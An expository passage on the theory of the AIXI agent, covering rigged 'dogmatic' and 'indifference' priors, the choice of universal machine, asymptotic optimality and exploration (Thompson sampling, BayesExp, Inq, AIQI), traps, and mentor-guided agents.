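Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. Like the commuter who never tries the bus, it may never receive the data that would correct a mistaken belief.

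### The dogmatic prior

Their main example is a prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, which they compare to a dogmatic ideology. The construction below follows the version in Leike's thesis, with a threshold ε of 0.01. Suppose the dogma is "always press left", and pressing left earns 0.02 per cycle on average, while pressing right would earn 1 every time.

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ. For each environment in it, build a twin that behaves in exactly the same way as long as the agent presses left. If the agent ever presses anything else, the twin gives it a reward of 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
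2. Take 99% of each environment's weight and give it to the twin. If ρ is the mixture of all the twins, the new mixture is

$$\xi' = 0.01\,\xi + 0.99\,\rho$$

3. Check that this is still a universal prior. Every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight, so all the weights remain above zero. The agent that maximizes value in ξ′ is therefore a genuine AIXI by Hutter's definition.
4. Compare the agent's options once it has learned what the left button pays. If it keeps pressing left, it expects 0.02 per cycle, because an environment and its twin treat an obedient agent alike. If it presses right, it expects 0 from the twins and at most 1 from the original environments, which gives at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. It presses left.

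The same comparison holds after every history in which the agent has obeyed. Obedience is the only optimal action as long as its expected value in ξ is above 0.01.

The agent also gains no evidence against the threat. Bayes' rule moves weight from one hypothesis to another only if the two assigned different probabilities to what happened. An environment and its twin assign the same probability to every percept an obedient agent can receive. After a million presses of the left button, the agent may know exactly how often the button gives a reward, but the twins still have a combined weight of 0.99.

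The agent may stop following the dogma if the reward it expects from doing so falls below the threshold, because it then has little to lose. A smaller ε makes this less likely. A contributor to *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the 2015 paper, imagines an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" because it believes that anything else leads to hell. Its operators could try to break the habit by withholding all reward. But if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward, such as one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the hardware, might keep the agent printing the sentence.

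Leike and Hutter use the prior to test AIXI on tasks far easier than the class of all computable environments. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay forever with any slot machine that pays something, however much more the next one pays. It can also repeat any loop of actions that earns some reward.

Suppose an agent doing sequence prediction earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma gets every third bit right. AIXI then also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while an agent that guesses at random gets half of them right.

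An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception. When the dogma requires an answer that the agent expects to be wrong, obedience earns it nothing, so it disobeys. Leike and Hutter describe this agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". An agent that looks further ahead obeys, because disobedience would risk the reward for the next bit on which the dogma's required answer is correct.

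The dogmatic prior also requires a class of environments in which one action can ruin all later rewards. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal agent learns to act well if the class contains only environments in which the agent can always recover, and if the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

### The indifference prior

The second bad prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles, and it makes all policies equally good. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that treats the first *m* bits of every program as a key, one bit per cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before passing the choice to the rest of the program, and if the bit is 0, it passes the action through unchanged.

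All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, so in the two-button game each press has an even chance of reaching the other button. The agent can't learn the key from experience, because the bit for one cycle is independent of the bit for the next. Each press therefore has an expected reward of ½, whichever button the agent chooses and whatever has happened so far. Over ten cycles, every policy has a value of 5 in the mixture.

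Every policy is then Bayes-optimal, so even the standard that uses weights rules out none of them, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This machine is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. It has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than planned, the result no longer holds. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, a limit of one mistake per bit allows all of the first *m* predictions to be wrong.

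### Intelligence scores at both extremes

The dogmatic prior greatly affects Legg-Hutter intelligence. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is arbitrarily close to the policy's in every environment. Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions from this result and a related construction.

Some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum. For any universal prior used for scoring, there is a computable policy that scores almost as low as possible. A second prior can be built with that policy as its dogma. The AIXI that uses the second prior follows the policy for as long as discounting leaves any significant reward to be earned, so its score under the first prior is almost as low as the policy's.

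AIXI can also be made to score badly by leaving it unchanged and changing the prior used to score it. Suppose that AIXI's first action is to press left. The new scoring prior can put 99% of its weight on an environment in which pressing left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Such a scoring prior exists for every deterministic version of AIXI, including one whose own prior is sensible.

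Finally, any computable policy comes close to the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter's example is "do nothing".

The corollaries show that two universal priors can disagree about almost all of the intelligence ordering, which Hutter believed to be reliable. In his thesis, Leike says that the results "seriously" challenge Hutter's claim that AIXI is universally optimal. He treats AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence until someone offers new arguments for its optimality.

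*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence. Apart from the treatment of future rewards, the main remaining parameter is the universal machine, and the choice of machine can change AIXI's score from the best to one of the worst.

### The search for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests that an ordinary programming language such as C++, with nothing odd added, should avoid the problem, but acknowledges that this is an unproven intuition.

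One could turn the instinct into a rule by requiring that the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short compiler. A rigged machine has very short programs for strange environments, so one might expect it to fail this test by needing a long compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the compiler lengths for their two bad machines.

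| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime *m* | *K*(*U*) + *K*(*m*) + a constant | *m* |
| Dogmatic prior, dogma π, threshold ε | *K*(*U*) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) + a constant | −log<sub>2</sub> ε, rounded up |

Here *K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine imitate itself. For an agent that lives 1,000 cycles, the last column's limit for the indifference prior is 1,000 bits, so a rule against long compilers might exclude that prior.

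The dogmatic prior is harder to detect. With a threshold of 0.01, the last column is only 7 bits, and the middle column is also small if the dogma is as simple as "always press left". Those 7 bits add at most 7 mistakes to the bound in prediction, but they can make an acting agent lose almost all the reward it could have earned in its lifetime.

The rule offers some protection against complicated dogmas, because the compiler's limit grows with the length of the program for the dogma. A policy that scores near the minimum in very many environments is probably quite complex. But someone still has to choose the reference machine, which Leike and Hutter identify as a more basic difficulty.

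Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He started by observing that strange computers are hard to imitate. His rigged computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading one bit, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one.

Müller therefore considered a random walk among computers. After a universal computer reads a random bit, it may respond to all further input as a different computer would. Another random bit may then lead to a third. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, these shares would measure how natural the computers are, and one could average over all the computers instead of choosing one.

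Müller proved that the walk never settles down. There is an infinite chain of universal computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can enter the chain and never leave it. He compares these computers to a virus because each imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

He gives a second reason. Relabelling a computer's outputs by a fixed computable scheme produces another computer, which would have to receive the same share as the original. There are infinitely many such schemes, and infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 1. The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of computers, but relabelling one of these sets gives another that works equally well, so an arbitrary choice of set replaces the arbitrary choice of computer.

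Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine would run into the same ambiguity. He proved this only for his own method, though his argument about relabelling is hard to avoid. That argument rules out a single correct machine but leaves room for a looser standard that excludes obviously rigged machines and accepts many others, which is all AIXI's defenders need. So far nobody has stated such a standard and proved that AIXI behaves well under every machine that meets it.

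Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, acknowledge that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This replaces the choice of machine with a choice of which sources are interesting. That may well be a better choice to face, but the resulting agent is still optimal only relative to it.

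### Wyeth's defence of AIXI

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI at the University of Waterloo, accepts the theorems but doesn't think they damage the theory. In his view, they show that AIXI's prior is not an ideal expression of total ignorance. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a machine builds some knowledge into the agent. He also thinks an agent should decline to explore when it expects exploration to do more harm than good. For example, it is sensible for an agent not to press a button if it believes that doing so almost certainly leads to hell.

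The second part of this defence is strong, and a case discussed in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* supports it. Two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far. An experiment would tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how likely the first theory is. A rule that forced every agent to explore at some minimum rate, whatever it believed, would sometimes require the experiment when it was far too dangerous.

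The first part is weaker. An ordinary prior may contain knowledge, but no one had a reason to choose the beliefs in the dogmatic prior. The same construction works for "always press left" and for "always press right". Each agent would be so sure that deviating leads to hell that it would never test this, yet at most one of them can be right. Wyeth's argument shows that both agents act rationally on their beliefs, which Leike and Hutter don't dispute, but it doesn't explain why an agent with arbitrary beliefs should be called optimal.

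Wyeth also points out that even a dogmatic AIXI learns correctly from the history it has, so people can correct its mistakes by supplying a suitable history. In the example with ε = 0.01, suppose an operator overrides the agent once and presses the right button, and the agent receives a reward of 1. All the twins predicted a reward of 0, so their combined weight drops from 0.99 to 0. The agent is left with the ordinary mixture and begins to behave normally.

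The remedy works only if the operator knows which belief to test. In the online discussion, one participant proposes a long training phase in which operators force the agent to try many actions. Another replies that the prior might give a large weight to a world like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No reasonable training phase would test that belief, and the agent might act on it later. Such a prior would make AIXI explore catastrophically, whereas the dogmatic prior makes it explore too little.

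Wyeth has since become less confident that a universal prior will give every hypothesis an appropriate weight, even if nobody has rigged the machine. The debate concerns an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that a short program might describe a universe whose inhabitants simulate other worlds and interfere with them at important moments. Because the program is short, Solomonoff's predictor gives it significant weight, which might change the predictor's forecasts.

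Wyeth at first rejected this argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is also inside it, but Solomonoff's predictor doesn't take this into account. It allows for data from the inside of a star as well as from a robot's sensors, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the robot. A hypothesis about simulators who are interested only in decision makers already contains part of this information, which may give it more weight than it deserves. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is harmless in practice, and he lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet. But if his concession is right, choosing a natural machine would not guarantee a sensible prior.

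### What remains once the prior is fixed

None of these results contradicts the statement that AIXI earns the most reward on average under its own prior. Genewein and colleagues include the prior in their statement of AIXI's optimality, so the counterexamples don't affect it. For most priors, the statement also excludes many policies. All four actions in the extended example are Pareto optimal, but only A is Bayes-optimal, with a value of 5.4 against 3.7 for the next best.

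How much the statement matters to someone depends on how far they accept the weights. A person who assigns μ2 a probability much higher than 0.10 may reasonably prefer D, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. Under the indifference prior, the statement is true of every agent.

AIXI's forecasts along its own history also become accurate under every universal prior, including the dogmatic one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states this guarantee for the rewards AIXI expects from its own policy. An AIXI that always presses left will eventually predict the rewards of pressing left accurately, though it may never learn what rewards pressing right would have given.

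## The demand that an optimal agent learn to do well in its actual world

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the dream of its field as an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and eventually learns to behave optimally there, so that it could learn chess just by playing. On this view, a claim of optimality should guarantee that the agent learns to do well in the true environment μ, whatever μ is and whatever prior the agent started with. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it press left forever is Bayes-optimal but does not meet this standard.

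An agent that must learn which environment it is in cannot do as well from the first cycle as one that already knows, so the demand concerns long-run performance. It also needs a benchmark, which can be what an informed agent would have earned from the beginning, or only what an informed agent could still earn from the learner's current position.

### Self-optimizing policies

Hutter used the stricter benchmark in 2002. Let *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>\*</sup> be the highest value that any policy has in μ over a lifetime of *m* cycles. A policy π is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its loss per cycle vanishes in every one of them as the lifetime grows:

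$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_\mu^{*} - V_\mu^{\pi}\right) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } m \to \infty, \text{ for every } \mu \text{ in the class}$$

In the two-button game, a policy that starts with the left button and switches if it gets no reward loses at most one reward in total. Its average loss per cycle is therefore at most a tenth of a reward over ten cycles and a thousandth over a thousand. Because this average approaches zero as the number of cycles grows, the policy is self-optimizing for those two environments.

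Hutter proved that if any policy at all is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Write π<sub>ξ</sub> for the Bayes-optimal policy and π for the self-optimizing one. Then

$$w_\mu\left(V_\mu^{*} - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V_\nu^{*} - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V_\nu^{*} - V_\nu^{\pi}\right)$$

The left side is the Bayes-optimal policy's loss in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight. No loss is negative, so the left side is at most the weighted sum of the policy's losses across all environments. That sum is at most the same sum for π, because π<sub>ξ</sub> has the highest value in the mixture. After everything is divided by *m*, the right side goes to zero as *m* grows, so the left side does too. Since *w*<sub>μ</sub> is a fixed positive number, the loss per cycle in the true environment must also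 go to zero.

The argument works for any positive weights, so where the theorem applies, a strange prior can delay learning but not prevent it. The delay may be long. If the true environment has weight one millionth, the inequality allows the Bayes-optimal policy a million times the loss that π might suffer.

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation and the action. The process is ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every state. For example, a taxi driver in a town where every junction can be reached from every other may lose time by taking a wrong turn, but can always get back on course.

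A crude policy meets the theorem's condition for this class. An agent with a lifetime of *m* cycles acts at random for about *m*<sup>2/3</sup> of them, estimates from the results how the world responds, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it experiments for 10,000 of them, or 1% of its life. An estimate from 10,000 trials typically has an error of about 1% too. For a lifetime of a billion cycles, both figures fall to 0.1%. Hutter lists bandits, classification tasks, repeated games and prediction problems among the other classes that have self-optimizing policies.

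Hutter points out that the theorem compares a series of agents, each built for a longer life than the last, rather than describing one agent that improves with age. A second version, which replaces the fixed lifetime with discounting, does concern a single agent, but for ergodic processes it requires the agent to look further and further ahead as it ages. Discounting in proportion to 1/*k*² in cycle *k* meets this requirement, but the popular constant discount factor doesn't. An agent with a factor of 0.9 gives most weight to the next ten or twenty cycles however old it is, so the reward it loses by experimenting never becomes small relative to the future reward it values.

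### One irreversible choice

The theorem's condition fails for the class of all computable environments. Hutter shows this with two environments that resemble the earlier choice between actions A and B. The agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. In μ0, action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell, while in μ1 the destinations are swapped.

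An agent that knows which environment it is in averages 1 per cycle in either one. An agent that doesn't know must choose before it has any evidence. If it takes action 0, it averages 0 in μ1, because it stays in hell however long it lives. If it tosses a coin, its expected average is ½ in each environment. No policy is self-optimizing for these two environments, so none is self-optimizing for a class that contains both, as AIXI's does.

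Hutter replies that nobody can blame an agent for failing at a task that no policy can solve. That is fair to AIXI, but it means that nobody can promise in this form that an agent will learn to do well in its true environment, if that environment can be any in the class for which he designed AIXI.

In his OnlyOne example, the combination lock described earlier, the difficulty is instead how long learning can take. A wrong setting does no lasting damage, so a policy that tries every setting in turn is self-optimizing for locks of a given size, although it may fail about 2<sup>*K*(μ)</sup> times first. With 20 switches, an agent that lives a billion cycles loses at most about 0.1% of its possible reward. With 40 switches, there are about a trillion settings, and the same agent will probably reach the end of its lifetime without opening the lock. The class of all computable environments contains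 combinations of every length, so a guarantee about the limit implies very little about how well an agent will do in a given lifetime.

### Measuring from where the agent stands

The more lenient benchmark does not count reward the agent has already lost. Let *h*<sub><*t*</sub> be the history before cycle *t*, and let value now mean the expected discounted reward from cycle *t* onward, divided by the total discount weight that remains. Without this division, every policy's value would shrink towards zero over time, so any two policies would eventually look equally good. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value.

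Lattimore and Hutter define two standards. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment μ in it,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{*}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds for the average gap:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V_\mu^{*}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

For random environments or policies, both limits must hold with probability 1.

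Suppose one slot machine pays two times in three and another pays one time in three. With a constant discount factor, an agent that plays the worse machine at cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the better one otherwise, is weakly but not strongly optimal. By cycle 10,000 it has made 100 bad choices, or 1%, and the share keeps falling. But it never stops making them, and its value dips by the same amount just before each one.

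The heaven-or-hell example doesn't prevent an agent from meeting either standard, because after the first cycle an agent in hell does as well as any agent could there.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and extended the result to agents that look infinitely far ahead and to any static prior. A static prior is a set of weights that the designer fixes at the start and that change afterwards only by Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter summarize the main idea of the proof as follows: AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because people usually assume that a Bayesian agent strikes a principled balance between exploring and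 using what it knows. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a sensible agent comes to stop exploring. There are two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of ½. The late button either never gives a reward or gives nothing until some unknown cycle and 1 at every press from then on. The prior assigns probability ½ to "never", ¼ to a start at cycle 0, 1/12 to cycle 1, 1/24 to cycle 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

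At cycle 0 the late button is worth trying. With probability ¼ it gives a reward, and the agent has a value of 1 from then on. With probability ¾ it doesn't, so the agent gives up one reward of ½ and its value is 0.45. The expected value of trying the button is therefore about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe.

Now suppose the agent tries the late button at cycle 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every start up to cycle 100, and by Bayes' rule the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try, at any later time, is worth at most

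$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \;\approx\; 0.455$$

This is less than ½, so the agent never presses the late button again. If the button starts giving reward at cycle 1,000, the agent keeps collecting ½ per cycle while an informed agent would collect 1. This gap remains in every later cycle, so it doesn't shrink on average either.

This failure can occur without a trap or a rigged prior. The agent could recover from every mistake in the example, and a prior that grows more pessimistic with each failure seems quite reasonable. The agent stops trying because another attempt would sacrifice some reward and almost certainly reveal nothing.

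AIXI learns to predict the results only of the actions it takes. In the example, the agent correctly predicts its own future reward after cycle 100. But asymptotic optimality also requires accurate beliefs about other courses of action, at least those that would earn more reward.

### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that meets the weak standard in all deterministic computable environments when the discount factor is constant. It keeps a list of these environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits its whole history. At each cycle *n*, with probability 1/*n*, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log *n* cycles.

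The bursts of random actions let the agent escape from a wrong model. Suppose it has settled on a model that fits everything so far but whose policy yields too little reward. With a constant discount factor, only a fixed number of future cycles matter much, say 20, and the bursts eventually last longer than that. Each burst then has the same tiny chance of containing the 20 actions that the true environment's best policy would have taken. After enough bursts this happens, the model's prediction fails, and the agent strikes the model from its list. Only finitely many environments come before the true one on the list, so the agent changes models only finitely often. The bursts become a negligible fraction of its cycles, roughly a hundred in the first million.

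A version of Hutter's 2002 theorem can't extend this success to AIXI. The theorem requires a self-optimizing policy, which must do well after every history, including one in which something else chose the actions. Lattimore and Hutter's agent does well only if it has chosen its own actions, because it learns from its own experiments. Lattimore and Hutter expected that AIXI with similar bursts of exploration added would also be weakly optimal.

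Researchers have since found less haphazard ways to explore, two of which Cohen and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the example with the late button, an agent that last failed at cycle 100 believes at cycle 1,000 that there is a chance of just under 1% that the button has begun to give reward. That chance is too small for AIXI to press the button. A Thompson sampler draws an environment where the button has begun to give reward about once in 115 draws, and then it presses the button and finds out. Bayes' rule never reduces the true environment's probability to zero, even in the long run, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and learns how much reward the best policy for it gets. If the agent expects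 even more reward in a false environment, it tests that expectation when it draws that environment and acts on it.

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Jan Leike later revised, mostly behaves like AIXI but calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring. Whenever that amount exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward for a time and follows the policy it expects to change its beliefs most. The threshold falls slowly, and the total left to learn is limited if the prior's entropy, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, is finite. With a million equally likely locks, for example, there are about 20 bits to learn. The exploratory periods therefore become rarer, and between them the agent has nearly accurate beliefs about every course of action within its horizon.

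Both agents are weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, but neither is Bayes-optimal. In the example, each further press of the late button lowers expected reward under the agent's own prior, so an agent with the same prior cannot be both Bayes-optimal and weakly asymptotically optimal.

Whether an agent can meet the weak standard also depends on how far ahead it looks. Lattimore and Hutter consider a discount weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) for cycle *k*, which means that an agent of age *t* gives half of the remaining weight to rewards after age 2*t*. An environment's best reward may then be available only after a run of bad actions that lasts from age *t* to age 2*t*. An agent that keeps trying such runs spends a fixed share of its life on them, so it is not optimal on average in an environment where they lead to nothing. If it stops trying them,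 it fails in an environment where they lead to the best reward. No deterministic policy, even an incomputable one, can therefore meet the weak standard in both kinds of environment.

Hutter's theorem works for a single agent in ergodic processes because the agent's horizon grows. As the horizon grows, an experiment of a given length takes up a smaller share of it. In the class of all computable environments, a longer horizon also makes the necessary experiments longer, so this advantage disappears.

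### When the strong standard is within reach

Lattimore and Hutter state in their 2011 abstract that no agent can satisfy the strong standard, but later papers present agents that do. Both results are correct, because Lattimore and Hutter's definition of a policy allows only one action for each history, which excludes policies that choose actions at random.

The 2011 proof starts with a world in which "up" always gives ½ and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing "down" three times in a row reduces the agent's value at the time by more than a quarter. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so if it is deterministic, it never does it again after some fixed cycle *T*. A second world is identical except that, after *T*, the third "down" in a row makes every further "down" give 1. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it never finds this reward.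 It earns ½ per cycle when it could have had a value of about 0.73.

An agent that uses chance may have no such *T*. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at cycle *t*. The probability goes to zero, as the strong standard requires, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million cycles and about 28 after a trillion. The agent is never certain to have explored for the last time, so nobody can build a world that waits until the agent has finished exploring.

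Two complications remain. First, if the agent commits to long experiments, its value drops each time it begins one, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never settles at zero. Second, a fixed exploration schedule can miss rare opportunities. If a world offers something to discover only at cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at cycle *t* will take only one of these infinitely many chances on average.

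The 2019 paper's agent, Inq (short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner"), deals with both. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to take those it expects to learn more from. It also decides at every cycle whether to continue, so even mid-expedition it will probably return to earning reward. Its exploration dies out only because it has less and less left to learn. Inq has some chance of carrying out any informative expedition, so the guarantee about predicting its own percepts extends to the alternatives that AIXI would leave untested.

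If its horizon stays bounded, Inq's value approaches the best possible with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones. Its inventors tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can do the same. They also tested a simplified version in simulated grids where one cell dispensed rewards. In a 10 by 10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In a 20 by 20 grid, it matched BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson sampler often drew an environment whose dispenser was too far away to plan for and then moved at random.

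*A Model-Free Universal AI* reaches almost the same standard by a different route. Its agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts directly how much discounted reward will follow each action, given its history, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a fixed small probability it acts at random instead. A fixed rate of exploration doesn't miss rare opportunities forever, but it always costs something, so AIQI can only be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that the gap eventually stays at or below a chosen ε:

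$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{*}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] \le \varepsilon$$

For a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof asks for at most one random action in a thousand.

The proof also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that one of the many candidate predictors AIQI weighs as it learns must be exactly right. But the rewards that follow an action depend on what AIQI does next, which depends on its predictions. The candidates must therefore include one that correctly accounts for an agent using those same candidates. *A Model-Free Universal AI* meets this requirement with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that may consult the device themselves. It answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

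AIQI is not self-optimizing, even approximately. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it may keep predicting that policy's rewards instead of its own. AIXI does not have this weakness. However, a policy that is strongly ε-optimal in every environment of a class also comes within ε of the highest value in the mixture late in its own history, so AIQI ends up close to Bayes-optimal. AIXI is Bayes-optimal throughout, but it may not end up close to optimal in the true environment.

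| Result | Policy | Horizon | Standard | Can a policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic | Any computable discounting | Strong | No |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic and computable | Any | Weak | No |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic | Grows with age, as with 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | Weak | No |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Random bursts, incomputable | Constant discount factor | Weak, in deterministic environments | Yes |
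| Cohen and colleagues (Inq) | Uses chance, incomputable | Bounded | Strong | Yes |
| *A Model-Free Universal AI* (AIQI) | Uses chance, needs a grain of truth | Constant discount factor | Strong, within ε | Yes |

The second row has a very short proof. Given any program for choosing between two actions, one can build a world that runs the program and gives a reward of 1 only for the action the program does not choose. The agent always gets 0 when it could have had 1. The 2019 paper notes that a simple change extends the argument to computable policies that use chance, so no program is strongly optimal among all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter don't find this too worrying. The hostile world has to be about as complex as the agent, and most of the world is not adversarial, although another learning agent might be.

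### Traps and the price of exploring

An agent can ruin itself and still be asymptotically optimal, because the criterion does not count past mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent which deliberately walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, since its policy there is as good as any. The 2019 paper makes the same concession about an agent that "commits suicide" in its first cycle and receives nothing afterwards. In the heaven-or-hell example, which makes Hutter's 2002 promise impossible to keep, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the guarantee is worthless.

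Cohen and colleagues show in their 2020 paper on curiosity that asymptotically optimal agents tend to ruin themselves in dangerous worlds. They assume that the true environment offers no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. They then prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it, each with at least some fixed probability of success.

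The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must try everything, again and again.

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to do something, such as steering off a bridge, but does it only *n* times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the true one until the agent does it once more, after which every reward is the maximum, forever. This world is computable if the true one is, so the agent's promise covers it.
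3. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world it passes up a perfect future at every bridge, so its value stays well below the best possible. It is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. Because the agent never stops making attempts, it is almost certain to be destroyed eventually. The same is true of weakly optimal agents if the share of their time that offers such opportunities does not shrink to zero. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even when the world contains a heaven.

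If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent can avoid it only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that condition incapacitated, because in the real world nearly any useful ability gives its owner some way to come to harm. This reading is looser than the theorem, and they accept that destruction could become inaccessible without a real loss of capacity, as it might if somebody made the agent's surroundings safe. The theorem also doesn't give a date, so the ruin may come very late. But an agent that is regularly exposed to danger can't rely on either exception.

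One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump, even if earlier jumps failed, because the class of all computable environments includes worlds whose laws change tomorrow. Ruling out such worlds, or treating them as too improbable to matter, requires a prior, and the optimality guarantee was supposed to hold without one.

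Orseau proved that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it stops exploring when it expects exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable in light of their own result, and Wyeth similarly defends an agent that leaves a dangerous button alone. But some universal priors make AIXI too timid or too bold, so its failure to be asymptotically optimal doesn't mean that it takes the right risks.

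Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee and an agent, Mentee, that meets it. Mentee never experiments on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose the next action. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. This holds in any computable environment if Mentee's horizon is bounded and its candidate models of the mentor include the right one. Mentee can also surpass the mentor. In a small simulated world with a trap, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, it isn't guaranteed to find rewards that the mentor's actions never reveal. Its safety also depends on the mentor avoiding disaster, so Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

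## What optimal performance under a time limit means, and why AIXI's optimality does not imply it

Pareto, Bayes and asymptotic optimality all leave out the time an agent spends computing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that an environment with a short description can still take a lot of computation to predict, and that a real agent benefits from doing that computation once and reusing the result. AIXI doesn't benefit from reuse, because it is defined as having unlimited computation.

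Hutter gives an example of a hard problem that becomes easy if computation takes no time. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a number of towns. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years to check them all. AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, outputs the shortest trip in its first cycle, because its definition includes a complete search that is assumed to take no time. Hutter calls this solution "unacceptable from a performance perspective".

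Hutter makes a similar point about code breaking. The RSA system protects a message with the product of two large prime numbers. The rule for recovering the message is short, so AIXI has very little to learn and decryption is easy for it, but finding the primes is extremely slow. Hutter considers this separation of data efficiency from computing time a key insight behind his theory.

### A game with a clock

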